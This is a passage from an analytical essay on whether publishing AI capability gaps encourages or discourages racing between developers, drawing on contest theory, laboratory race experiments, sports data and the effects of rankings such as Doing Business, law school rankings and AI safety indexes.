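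The results differ near the end of a contest, when everyone knows the goal is reachable. If the prize is modest, a leaderboard makes both contestants work at full effort until one reaches the milestone, and then the other quits. With no announcements, neither quits, but each becomes more worried about being behind. If the milestone takes a year on average and finishing takes another half a year, a contestant still short of the milestone after a year without news should put the chance that its rival has reached it at 39 per cent. Eventually both reduce their effort without stopping. The organiser again does best by making announcements at intervals, because news that nobody is ahead reassures the contestants.

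### When the aim is less racing

Much of this advice reverses if the aim is to slow AI development. If everyone knows the goal is reachable and the prize isn't enough to keep a laggard in the race, immediately publishing the leader's success gets the laggard to quit. If nobody is sure the goal is reachable, it is better to keep breakthroughs quiet and publicise failures.

But reversing the organiser's ranking doesn't always produce the slowest race. When the milestone is uncertain and the final prize is large enough to keep laggards in, anyone finishing is less likely with a leaderboard than with secrecy. But if someone does finish, they finish sooner, because no contestant drops out without knowing that a rival has made a breakthrough. An advocate of pacing would welcome the lower chance of finishing but dislike the greater speed.

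*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) finds that immediate disclosure produces the most innovation when the winner takes everything, but that combining a different disclosure rule with a different division of the prize can produce more. Several AI companies already sell competing models, so results for winner-takes-all contests may not apply to AI.

Publishing a lag mostly has the competition effect, because by the time CAISI measures how far DeepSeek trails an American model, that model exists and DeepSeek knows that the American model's level of capability is reachable. A report on what a new model can do encourages rivals more. Describing Claude Mythos's hacking ability without ranking anybody would still have shown other developers that such a model was possible, so leaving out the comparison doesn't remove every incentive to race.

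Whether publication raises or lowers a follower's effort also depends on what the follower already believes. Suppose a company is either two months behind or eight and doesn't know which. A crash programme costs 20. It gives the company an even chance of a prize worth 100 if the gap is two months, and no chance if it is eight. The programme is worth the money if the company thinks the chance of a two-month gap is above 40 per cent.

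| Company's estimate of the chance that the gap is short | Average spending if nobody publishes | Average spending if the true gap is public |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20 | 10 |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 6 |

Half the time, publication stops an optimistic follower that would otherwise have pushed. It also sometimes brings in a pessimistic follower that would otherwise have stayed out. The example assumes that the follower's own estimate is right on average. If the follower is overconfident, publishing a long gap does even more to prevent a wasted push.

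DeepSeek was closer to the frontier by its own figures than by CAISI's. If its managers believed the company's figures but also trusted CAISI, CAISI's estimate of a longer lag was more likely to discourage a push than to provoke one. The danger for the leader is overestimating its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this can cause the leader to invest too much in capability, whereas a contestant that learns it is far behind may give up.

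### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

A losing contestant can also take more risks. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose a risky line of research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) applies a similar idea to technologies that could cause a disaster for everyone.

In one model, two states learn about a technology at random over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, a version at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time the state tries to use it, and a version one level below has a 1 per cent chance. The laggard can build only the basic version, which is at its limit. If it catches up, it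 can deploy that same version at a risk of 1 per cent instead of 11.

What the laggard does depends on its prospects and on enmity, which here is the cost of losing as a share of the cost of disaster. Call enmity *e*, and let *a* be the chance that one attempt with the basic version ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. Under certain conditions on the other risks and the speed of progress, Stafford and colleagues show that the danger depends on *e* × *a*:

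- If the product is no more than twice the risk of the safer option, both states can wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no danger at either gap.
- At middling values the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- Above a higher threshold the laggard gambles at once, so a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

In the example, where *a* is 13 per cent, both states can wait if enmity is below about 0.15. In all three cases, Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour consistent with their interests, so real rivals could behave more dangerously.

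This conflicts with the simple safety models, in which a narrower gap is always more dangerous in a fully decisive race. Teams in those models can't wait and learn. If Stafford and colleagues are right about hostile rivals, an estimate that puts China well behind could describe a more dangerous situation than one that puts it level. But the states in their model already know each other's positions, so the model can't show what happens when somebody publishes them.

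The model also leaves out the extra effort a laggard might make to catch up, because effort doesn't affect how fast a state progresses. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if laggards could drop out, effort and corner-cutting would probably be greatest around the point where the follower is about to give up. That would make some wide gaps worse to report than others. A government told that it is eight months behind and falling further back could see this as its last chance to catch up if it fears defeat, or as a reason to quit if it doesn't.

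### Gaps that allow a deal

Rivals may also be able to agree not to race, depending on the gap between them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a bargain modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power, and in return they give up nuclear weapons. In the AI version, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous kind of system.

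When the rewards for winning are high, a bargain in which the leader shares something and the laggard stays out of the race requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to stay out. One that is very far behind poses so little threat that the leader has no need to share anything. If incremental advances in AI bring little benefit, the bargain only requires the laggard to be far enough behind.

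A leader can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology, even where paying the laggard would fail. If the payments were spread over time, the leader would have no reason to continue them once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that a sharing deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

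Negotiators would therefore want to know whether a seven-month lag falls within the range that allows a deal. They can't learn this from the model, because nobody has converted its units of knowledge into months. They could use a confidential estimate of the lag, but both sides could check a published one, and China would have little reason to trust a secret American figure that made its bargaining position look weak. The bargain is nearly the opposite of Amodei's proposal to stop Chinese developers from copying American models.

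### Hidden progress

Racers have some control over what others can measure. A leader should announce every success if the news will make its rival quit, as contestants do near the end of the contest in Bimpikis and colleagues' model. But a rival may adapt instead of quitting, which gives the leader a reason to keep quiet.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one. Suppose the old method takes four years on average, while the new one takes two years to discover and one more to use. Both firms should start by looking for the new method. Once one finds it, the other has a one-in-six chance of finishing first if it keeps searching and a one-in-five chance if it switches to the old method. So a firm that learns of its rival's breakthrough should stop searching and develop the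 product with the old method.

A firm that finds a new method could patent it and license it to its rival, which would speed up the work of both firms. But the rival would learn from the patent that it is behind, and because it could then switch methods, it would pay less for the licence. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their breakthroughs when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects those who were already using a method in secret. With smaller prizes or weaker protection, firms may disclose and license their breakthroughs.

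Bargaining over patent licences is probably not central to competition between AI developers, but the effect of high stakes could still apply to them. As the prize grows, developers would have more reason to hide their best work, so estimates based on released models would become less reliable just when people care about them most. An official tester with access to unreleased models could correct these estimates, unless developers stop cooperating because they expect it to publish its findings.

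### Inference from silence

Rivals can learn from what a publisher leaves out. In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm that has secretly made the same discovery as its rival can challenge the rival's patent. If the firm doesn't, the rival can conclude that the firm has no breakthrough.

The same reasoning applies to an agency that reports only results it likes. Suppose readers think a wide gap and a narrow one are equally likely before a test. The agency never publishes narrow gaps. It publishes 80 per cent of wide ones, and delays or staff shortages hold up the rest. If it publishes nothing, the chance that the gap is narrow is

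0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

So an agency that suppresses narrow gaps to avoid alarm will cause alarm every time it is silent, including the one time in six when its test found a wide gap. Readers learn much less from silence if the agency publishes irregularly. If it published only 20 per cent of wide gaps, silence would raise the chance of a narrow one to just 56 per cent. Readers also learn much less when silence has an obvious outside cause, such as the order to stop publishing that CAISI reportedly received in June 2026.

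If the publisher stays silent until a date fixed in advance, its silence doesn't cause this problem, because it would have stayed silent whatever it had found. Bimpikis and colleagues use this to explain why a fixed silent period is better for the organiser than announcements at random times. With random timing, each day without an announcement is still slightly bad news.

### Push or resignation

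A reported gap should lead the follower to give up if progress builds up slowly, nobody can copy it, and the leader can see a challenge coming and respond. Giving up is also more likely if the race has a definite end, the prize is modest, and the follower must fund itself. The follower is more likely to try to catch up if luck or copying can close the gap, if the prize is large enough to justify spending on a small chance of winning, or if losing seems almost as bad as a disaster. Government funding can also keep a company racing long after its investors would have given up.

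The United States and China seem closer to the conditions in which a visible gap leads competitors to try harder than to those in which the one behind gives up. Chinese developers can learn from American models, and both governments treat the prize as enormous. Smaller, unprofitable Chinese companies are the most likely to give up, but even they would do so only if the gap were wide, and a published lag of seven months may not look hopeless to anyone.

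The leader in the four-step race slows down once its only rival has quit, but this is also less reassuring when there are more than two competitors. If every Chinese developer quit, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with each other.

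## Experiments and tournaments in which players see who is ahead

The models give different predictions about whether a contestant who learns that it is behind will give up, work harder or take more risks. Experiments can show what people actually do. But most race experiments show everyone the score, and testing whether publication matters requires comparing people who can see the gap with people who can't.

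That is true of the experiment closest to AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and had each play a company in a technological race.

### A race between Safe and Unsafe

In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did.

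However, the winner might lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser ran no such risk and kept the points from the individual rounds.

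Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each over a race of average length. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore predicted less Unsafe play at 90 per cent than at 60. They preregistered this prediction, committing to it before they collected the data, but players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk, which they measured with a choice between lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices, but these attitudes did not.

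Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later and recruited it separately. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. The differences between groups were not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### What the players responded to

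After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was 0.64 (p = 0.001), or 0.61 (p = 0.002) if the regression also included the player's own choice in the first round. Either coefficient nearly doubles the odds of an Unsafe choice, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

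Some of this may reflect certain pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, rather than players responding to their rivals. The coefficient fell to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered regression, which allowed for such differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient on a player's lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048) with the first-round choice included and −0.238 (p = 0.113) without it. A negative number means that players were less likely to choose Unsafe when they were ahead, and more likely when they were behind. However, both figures apply only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Adding up the regression's other terms gives the effect of one extra step of lead in the remaining cases:

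| Choices in the previous round | First-round choice left out | First-round choice included |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

So after choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Since players chose Unsafe more than half the time, the top row probably applies to a minority of rounds. Simpler regressions with a single coefficient for position give a positive value (0.11 or 0.07) that is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

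Position is hard to interpret in this game because it is a running count of past choices. Each Unsafe choice beyond the rival's total adds half a step to a player's lead. Players who prefer Unsafe will therefore tend to be ahead and to keep choosing it, which could hide any tendency to relax when ahead. Controlling for the first-round choice removes only part of this problem. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their coefficients are associations and do not show what caused a choice.

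Players who were behind may also have had a reason other than catching up to choose Unsafe. The loser runs no risk and Unsafe pays more in every round, so a player who is certain to lose should always choose it. A company losing the AI race has no such protection, since its own unsafe system could still do harm.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only stable strategy starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. It does well partly because a player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival never faces the winner's risk. That would be a strange reason for an AI company to aim for second place. With little noise in the model, Unsafe play almost disappears at 90 per cent, but real players still chose Unsafe more often than Safe at that risk. The model fits the data best when it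 assumes that people imitate success only loosely and often switch strategy at random.

The experiment can't show whether disclosure made players more or less careful, because all players could always see their rival's choices, points, risk and progress. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to relieve the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. Their data could equally support the opposite advice, because if players copied Unsafe choices because they saw them, showing those choices helped to spread them. The effect of publicity may depend on whether it mostly reveals care or carelessness, and in this game there was slightly more carelessness. An estimate like CAISI's shows how capable a rival is but not how careful it has been.

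### Hiding the score

Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), in *Feedback and Incentives*, did vary what players could see, though in a much simpler contest. They had 208 students in Lyon add up sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Some earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. Others competed in pairs, where the higher scorer earned €17 and the lower scorer earned nothing. Depending on the group, students saw their partner's score only at the end, once at half-time, or continuously. Each desk had a newspaper for anyone who wanted to give up.

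Among the 120 students who competed for the prize, feedback made no significant difference to the average score or the number of answers attempted, but it did affect how accurately the losers worked.

| In the tournament | No feedback | Half-time | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers attempted by the loser | 83 | 77 | 77 |
| Correct answers by the loser | 73 | 65 | 61 |
| Loser's answers that were wrong | 12.5% | 15.2% | 20.4% |
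| Winner's answers that were wrong | 9.1% | 11.3% | 8.6% |

With continuous feedback, a fifth of the losers' answers were wrong, compared with an eighth when they couldn't see the score. The average gap between winner and loser also doubled, from 15 correct answers to 30. The difference between half-time feedback and none was not statistically significant, but only 14 pairs got feedback at half-time, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

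Eriksson and colleagues think seeing the score caused stress. It may instead have been a distraction, but they point out that a distraction should have affected the winners as well. Errors also rose among students who earned a fixed amount per answer, regardless of how their partner did. In that group, the lower scorer in each pair went from getting 12 per cent of answers wrong to 19 per cent.

The safety models don't include anything like this. In those models, a team gives up care to gain speed, but these students became less accurate without attempting more answers. If developers react the same way, a public ranking could worsen safety work at a company that never decided to take more risk. But a student loses a few seconds to an arithmetic mistake, and nobody else checks the answer. A company can have several people review its tests, and might do so more thoroughly when it knows the work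 is under pressure.

Of the 38 students who could see the score and were behind at half-time, 36 lost, but nearly all of them kept working to the end. Only three students in the tournament stopped early. All three had continuous feedback, and at least two of them won. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the losers kept working because they didn't want to lose face or think of themselves as quitters.

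Other studies they review have less uniform results. Fershtman and Gneezy (2005) had students race either side by side or separately. Running side by side didn't make them faster, and it led more of them to drop out only when the prizes were large. Müller and Schotter (2007) found that less able workers dropped out when there were few promotions to win. If quitting becomes more common as the stakes rise, a contest for €17 is weak evidence of how a company would decide whether to spend another billion dollars on computing power.

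Seeing other people's work may increase effort when pay doesn't depend on results. Falk and Ichino (2006) paid people a flat sum to stuff envelopes, and they stuffed more when they worked in pairs and could see each other's output. Mas and Moretti (2009) found that supermarket cashiers worked faster alongside productive colleagues, but the effect was significant only when they could observe each other. A salaried engineer might likewise work harder after seeing a league table, even if the company's strategy stayed the same.

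### Investing from in front and from behind

In patent-race experiments, two players decide how much to invest while both can see where they stand. Kassab and Xie found that tied players put in the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least. Players also invested more if knowledge had spilled over in the previous round. This gives some support to the idea that copying keeps Chinese developers in the race, though the experiment was about patents in general.

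Zizzo's earlier experiment (2002) gave the theory of Harris and Vickers only limited support. Leaders invested no more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, but this may not have been because they were tied, since players in general invested more the further they had progressed.

These results suggest that a reported near-tie could increase spending, but they give little reason to be confident that a reported gap will reduce it. Players in both experiments always knew the gap, so the results don't rule out that they would have behaved in much the same way if they had been guessing at it.

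### Gambling to catch up

A contestant can also respond to a gap by gambling. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two people choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. In their theory, the right choice depends on the size of the lead and on how strongly the two players' luck is correlated. People in the laboratory mostly behaved as predicted.

An invented example shows why shared luck matters. A leader is 5 points ahead, and a gamble changes a player's score by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5.

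| Who gambles | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| Only the follower | 16% |
| Both, with separate luck | 24% |
| Both, with the same luck | 0% |

If the players' gambles succeed or fail independently, the leader should play safe while the follower gambles. But if the gambles would succeed or fail together, the leader can protect the lead by copying the follower. Two AI developers that skip the same test on similar models might be in that position, since a flaw in one model would probably be in the other too. The leader would then have a competitive reason to match the follower's shortcuts, even though both could end up with a dangerous product.

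Professional sport offers larger prizes and more experienced competitors. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies weightlifters, who must announce before each lift the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight improves a lifter's rank if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announcement shows how much risk a lifter chose, separately from how well the lift went.

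Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. According to *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, an earlier version of the study, risk increased from the top of the ranking down to sixth place, and lifters ranked below that made safer attempts. If developers behave the same way, a published ranking would mainly encourage risk-taking by companies within reach of the lead, since those far behind would have little to gain from a gamble.

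Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected. This is nearly the reverse of the result in Lyon, where the students who were behind made the extra mistakes. Perhaps the lifters were stressed because a medal depended on their next lift, and the students because their score kept getting worse.

Genakos and Pagliero describe their result as an effect of revealing relative performance, but all the weightlifters know the ranking. The researchers compare lifters at different ranks, who may also differ in ability and ambition. A lifter in sixth place might take the same risks without seeing the ranking, just by guessing that the leaders were slightly ahead. A failed lift also mainly affects the lifter, whereas a failed gamble on AI safety could hurt people outside the contest.

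### Role-playing an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually ended up racing. They often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. In many games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players regularly stole each other's models and methods, so secrecy about capabilities often didn't last.

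These games are weak evidence about whether to publish. The designers set them up to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it isn't surprising that players raced and risked catastrophe. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped write the paper. There was also no comparison group of otherwise identical games in which players had different amounts of information about who was ahead. The games are more useful for suggesting reactions that a simple experiment would leave out, such as sabotage by the side that expects to lose.

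### How people differ from the models

People in these studies behave most like the contestants in the models when the race is close. Tied players invest most, at least in Kassab and Xie's experiment, and lifters within reach of the leaders take the most risk. Both findings fit the worry about reporting a near-tie.

People who are well behind fit the models less well. In the model of the four-step patent race, a follower two steps behind stops spending at once. The students in Lyon carried on when they had almost no chance of winning, and their opponents, who could have eased off, mostly carried on too. Part of the reason must be that students who have already come for the session lose little by adding up a few more numbers. The discouragement effect is probably stronger among companies that have to justify their spending to investors.

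People also seem to respond less to the size of the danger than they do in the models. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent. If the same is true of AI developers, the formulas that turn a gap into an exact level of safety are too precise to guide a publisher. But the players competed for a prize of only £2 and played a single race, so they had little reason or opportunity to learn.

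### Putting disclosure to the test

None of these experiments both includes a safety choice and randomly assigns who sees the gap. Fernández Domingos and Han's game has the safety choice, and the Lyon experiment varied what people could see. An experiment with both could use the rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A computer would give each of two players a random capability, so that their positions didn't depend on earlier choices. Each would then trade capability for safety as in the model, and if the winner's system failed, both would lose their earnings. Before drawing the capabilities, the computer would decide at random whether both players would see both numbers or each would see only their own, much as Epoch commits to publishing before it knows the scores.

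The experimenter could set enmity by choosing how much the loser receives when the winner succeeds safely. Two versions would be especially informative because the model predicts opposite effects of disclosure in them.

| Capabilities range from zero to | Loser's share of the prize | Predicted risk, own number only | Predicted risk, both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.42 |

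If disclosure raised the risk in the upper row and reduced it in the lower row, that would be good evidence that the model's conditions are the right ones. If it had the same effect in both, a publisher would have little reason to use the model to decide when to publish.

The experiment would not be expensive. If the model's predictions were accurate, about 125 pairs in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in the upper row at the usual level of significance. The difference in the lower row would need about 196 pairs in each group, bringing the total to just under 1,300 people. Fernández Domingos and Han paid each player at most £7, so payments at that rate would total about £9,000, before the recruitment platform's fees and replacements for dropouts. Real people would probably respond less strongly than the model predicts, which would require a larger sample.

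Further groups could address questions that the basic version leaves out:

- Players could estimate their rival's capability before seeing it, which would show whether they start out too alarmed and whether an accurate number calms them.
- Some pairs could receive an estimate with a wide margin of error, or two estimates that conflict, as AI developers do.
- Some could see how careful their rival had been in earlier races without seeing its capability, which would separate publicity about conduct from publicity about standing.
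- A third person could play a government that sees the gap and decides which player to fund.

The last addition may matter most for AI, because governments and investors learn more from a published estimate than developers do. Disclosure might make the race more dangerous without changing the two players' own choices, if the third person reliably gave the money to whoever was behind.

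## What published rankings do to those they rank

A published ranking can change what a country or company does even if it tells it nothing new, because investors, customers and voters read it too. Supporters of public AI estimates rely on such readers when they argue that publication makes powerful organisations more accountable. Other rankings have existed long enough to show whether those ranked change their behaviour, and whether they do so in the way the publisher hoped.

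### The Doing Business ranking

From 2006 the World Bank ranked countries by how cheap, quick and simple their rules made it to run a business. It wanted governments to compete. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a Bank staff report from 2005: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

Many governments wanted to rank higher on the index. Doshi and colleagues found press stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index, and half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Russia planned to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms.

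But governments might have simplified their rules anyway, as simpler rules were already fashionable among economists. To separate the effect of the ranking from the fashion, Doshi and colleagues tested whether the cost and difficulty of starting a business fell faster in 134 countries once the full ranking appeared. They controlled for national income, growth, type of government, World Bank loans and the previous year's value. Converted into percentages, their estimates of the change that came with the ranking are:

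| What a new business needs | No allowance for an existing trend | Allowing for an existing trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −9.7% | 0.0% |
| Fees and other costs | −10.9% | −5.1% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Days | −8.2% | −3.2% |

Once Doshi and colleagues allow for a trend, only the falls in costs and procedures come close to the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and both narrowly miss it. They call the effects modest, but these are first-year effects, and their equation carries most of each change into the following year. If the pressure from the ranking stayed the same, costs would eventually be about 15 per cent lower and procedures about 9 per cent lower.

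The test has no comparison group, because every country entered the full ranking at the same time. Anything else that changed worldwide around 2006 could explain the result. On the other hand, the Bank had been publishing the data since 2002 and lists of the best and worst countries since 2005, so some governments had probably reacted before the period the test covers.

An experiment on investors gives cleaner evidence about one way the ranking might work. Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to recommend investing there. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and others that it ranked 130th. Compared with giving no rank, a rank of 130th reduced the average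 answer by about one point, while a rank of 30th made no significant difference.

So in the experiment a bad rank hurt and a good one hardly helped, though nobody invested any money. If AI investors react the same way, publishing a gap would make it harder for the trailing company to raise money and do little for the leader. That would help anyone who hopes publishing the gap will discourage followers, unless a government replaced the missing funding.

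A second experiment, which Doshi and colleagues mention only briefly, is closer to the AI question because it concerns a rival. They told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th and varied what they said about China. People who read that China ranked high cared more about India's rank and gave higher priority to improving the business climate. If the same happens with AI, voters who learn that a rival country is ahead may demand that their own catch up, regardless of what their own country's systems can do.

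### Reforms chosen for the ranking

Countries with reform committees made 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They also gained about twice as many places per reform, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. (Governments that set up committees were presumably keener on reform to begin with, so the committees can't take all the credit.)

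Narendra Modi promised to raise India from 130th to 50th in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and later to 30th. His officials drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly, and cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. They also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score and ranked India's states against each other. India later rose 30 places in a single year. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have made reforms anyway, but that the index determined much of what he reformed.

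It is less clear that business became easier. The index mostly measured formal rules, and Doshi and colleagues cite research by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett that found those rules largely unrelated to what firms reported. In some low-ranked countries, firms got construction permits faster than in higher-ranked ones. Countries also got no credit for protecting workers or the environment, so a government could improve its rank by removing a safeguard that took time or money to follow.

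### Pressure on the publisher

Governments that care about a ranking have a reason to influence whoever compiles it. In June 2020 World Bank staff reported irregularities in two editions of Doing Business, and the Bank paused the next one. According to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, China should have fallen to 85th in the 2018 edition but stayed at 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved country, and Azerbaijan should have ranked higher.

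The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the improper changes. According to Press Herald, the firm's lawyers concluded in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to change China's data. Staff first tried adding Hong Kong's results to China's, according to press reports quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, and eventually altered three of China's indicators. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. The World Bank (2021) ended the ranking the day after the date on the lawyers' report, saying that trust in its research was "vital".

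The Bank had financial reasons to please both countries. Verdict describes Saudi Arabia as a well-paying client for the Bank's advice and China as a likely source of future funding. Epoch's contracts with AI companies and CAISI's place in the American government are similar ties.

Publishing the method would not have prevented this, because officials altered the data that went into the formula. Staff complaints brought the changes to light. Outsiders have a better chance of catching altered AI results, because they can run public benchmarks on released models themselves. They can't do that with private tests or unreleased models.

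### Law schools

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools. Most staff at these schools dislike the ranking, but they can't ignore it because applicants, former students and employers read it. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes champagne and bonuses after a school rises, and emergency meetings and fears of dismissal after it falls.

In a 2007 article summarised in ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?*, Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms behind reactions to rankings. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If good applicants avoid a school because it has dropped a few places, its student body gets weaker and it then deserves the lower rank, even if the original drop was noise. The other is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. A school that is good at training local public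 defenders and one that is good at producing scholars become 40th and 55th on the same list, and both start looking for ways to move up.

Schools worked out which parts of the ranking formula they could control and set targets for the test scores and grades of the students they admitted. Some used formulas to choose applicants who would raise the averages. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports on a later article by the same two sociologists, who interviewed 137 administrators and teachers. The sociologists concluded that most law schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and that many spent heavily on what amounted to an arms race.

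Interviews can show that gaming was common, but not what share of the schools' response it made up. Gaming is also hard to separate from real improvement. A school that moves scholarship money to applicants with high test scores does get students with higher scores, though it may teach them no better and may turn away poorer applicants. However much the schools spent, they couldn't all rise, because one school could move up only if another moved down.

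### Grading AI companies on conduct

Two indexes rank AI developers on how they behave rather than how capable their models are. Researchers outside the companies started one of them, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), to encourage responsible business practices and public accountability. It originally had 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model.

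The index seemed to work at first. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 developers, which disclosed significant new information that counted towards their scores. They probably released some of it in response to the index. They scored highest on subjects such as their models' basic features and capabilities, where disclosure is fairly easy and helps attract customers.

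The improvement didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A change in the questions or in the companies scored can also lower the average, so this doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. But an 18-point drop would be surprising if public scoring had a strong and lasting effect on disclosure. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average. The code may have made them more open, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

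The other index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades companies from A to F on safety practices, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Fortune (2025) reported the December 2025 grades, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July 2026 grades. There was also an edition in July 2025.

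| Edition | Companies | Highest grades | Lowest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | Anthropic C | Meta F |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C+ or C | the other five D or D− |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

The top three labs scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4 in July 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The best grade has barely changed since 2024.

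Meta is the most promising example of a company that improved. It rose from sixth to fourth between the last two editions, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) commends its more detailed safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will handle severe risks. But Meta gained one of those two places only because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute also notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law explains Meta's new framework at least as well as the index does.

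Meanwhile the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some made their promises depend on what competitors do. The panel criticised this severely, yet Anthropic still came first. A company can lower its standards without losing its place if its closest rivals lower theirs too. Perhaps the companies would have weakened their pledges further without the index, but concern about falling behind seems to have mattered more to them than a grade for conduct.

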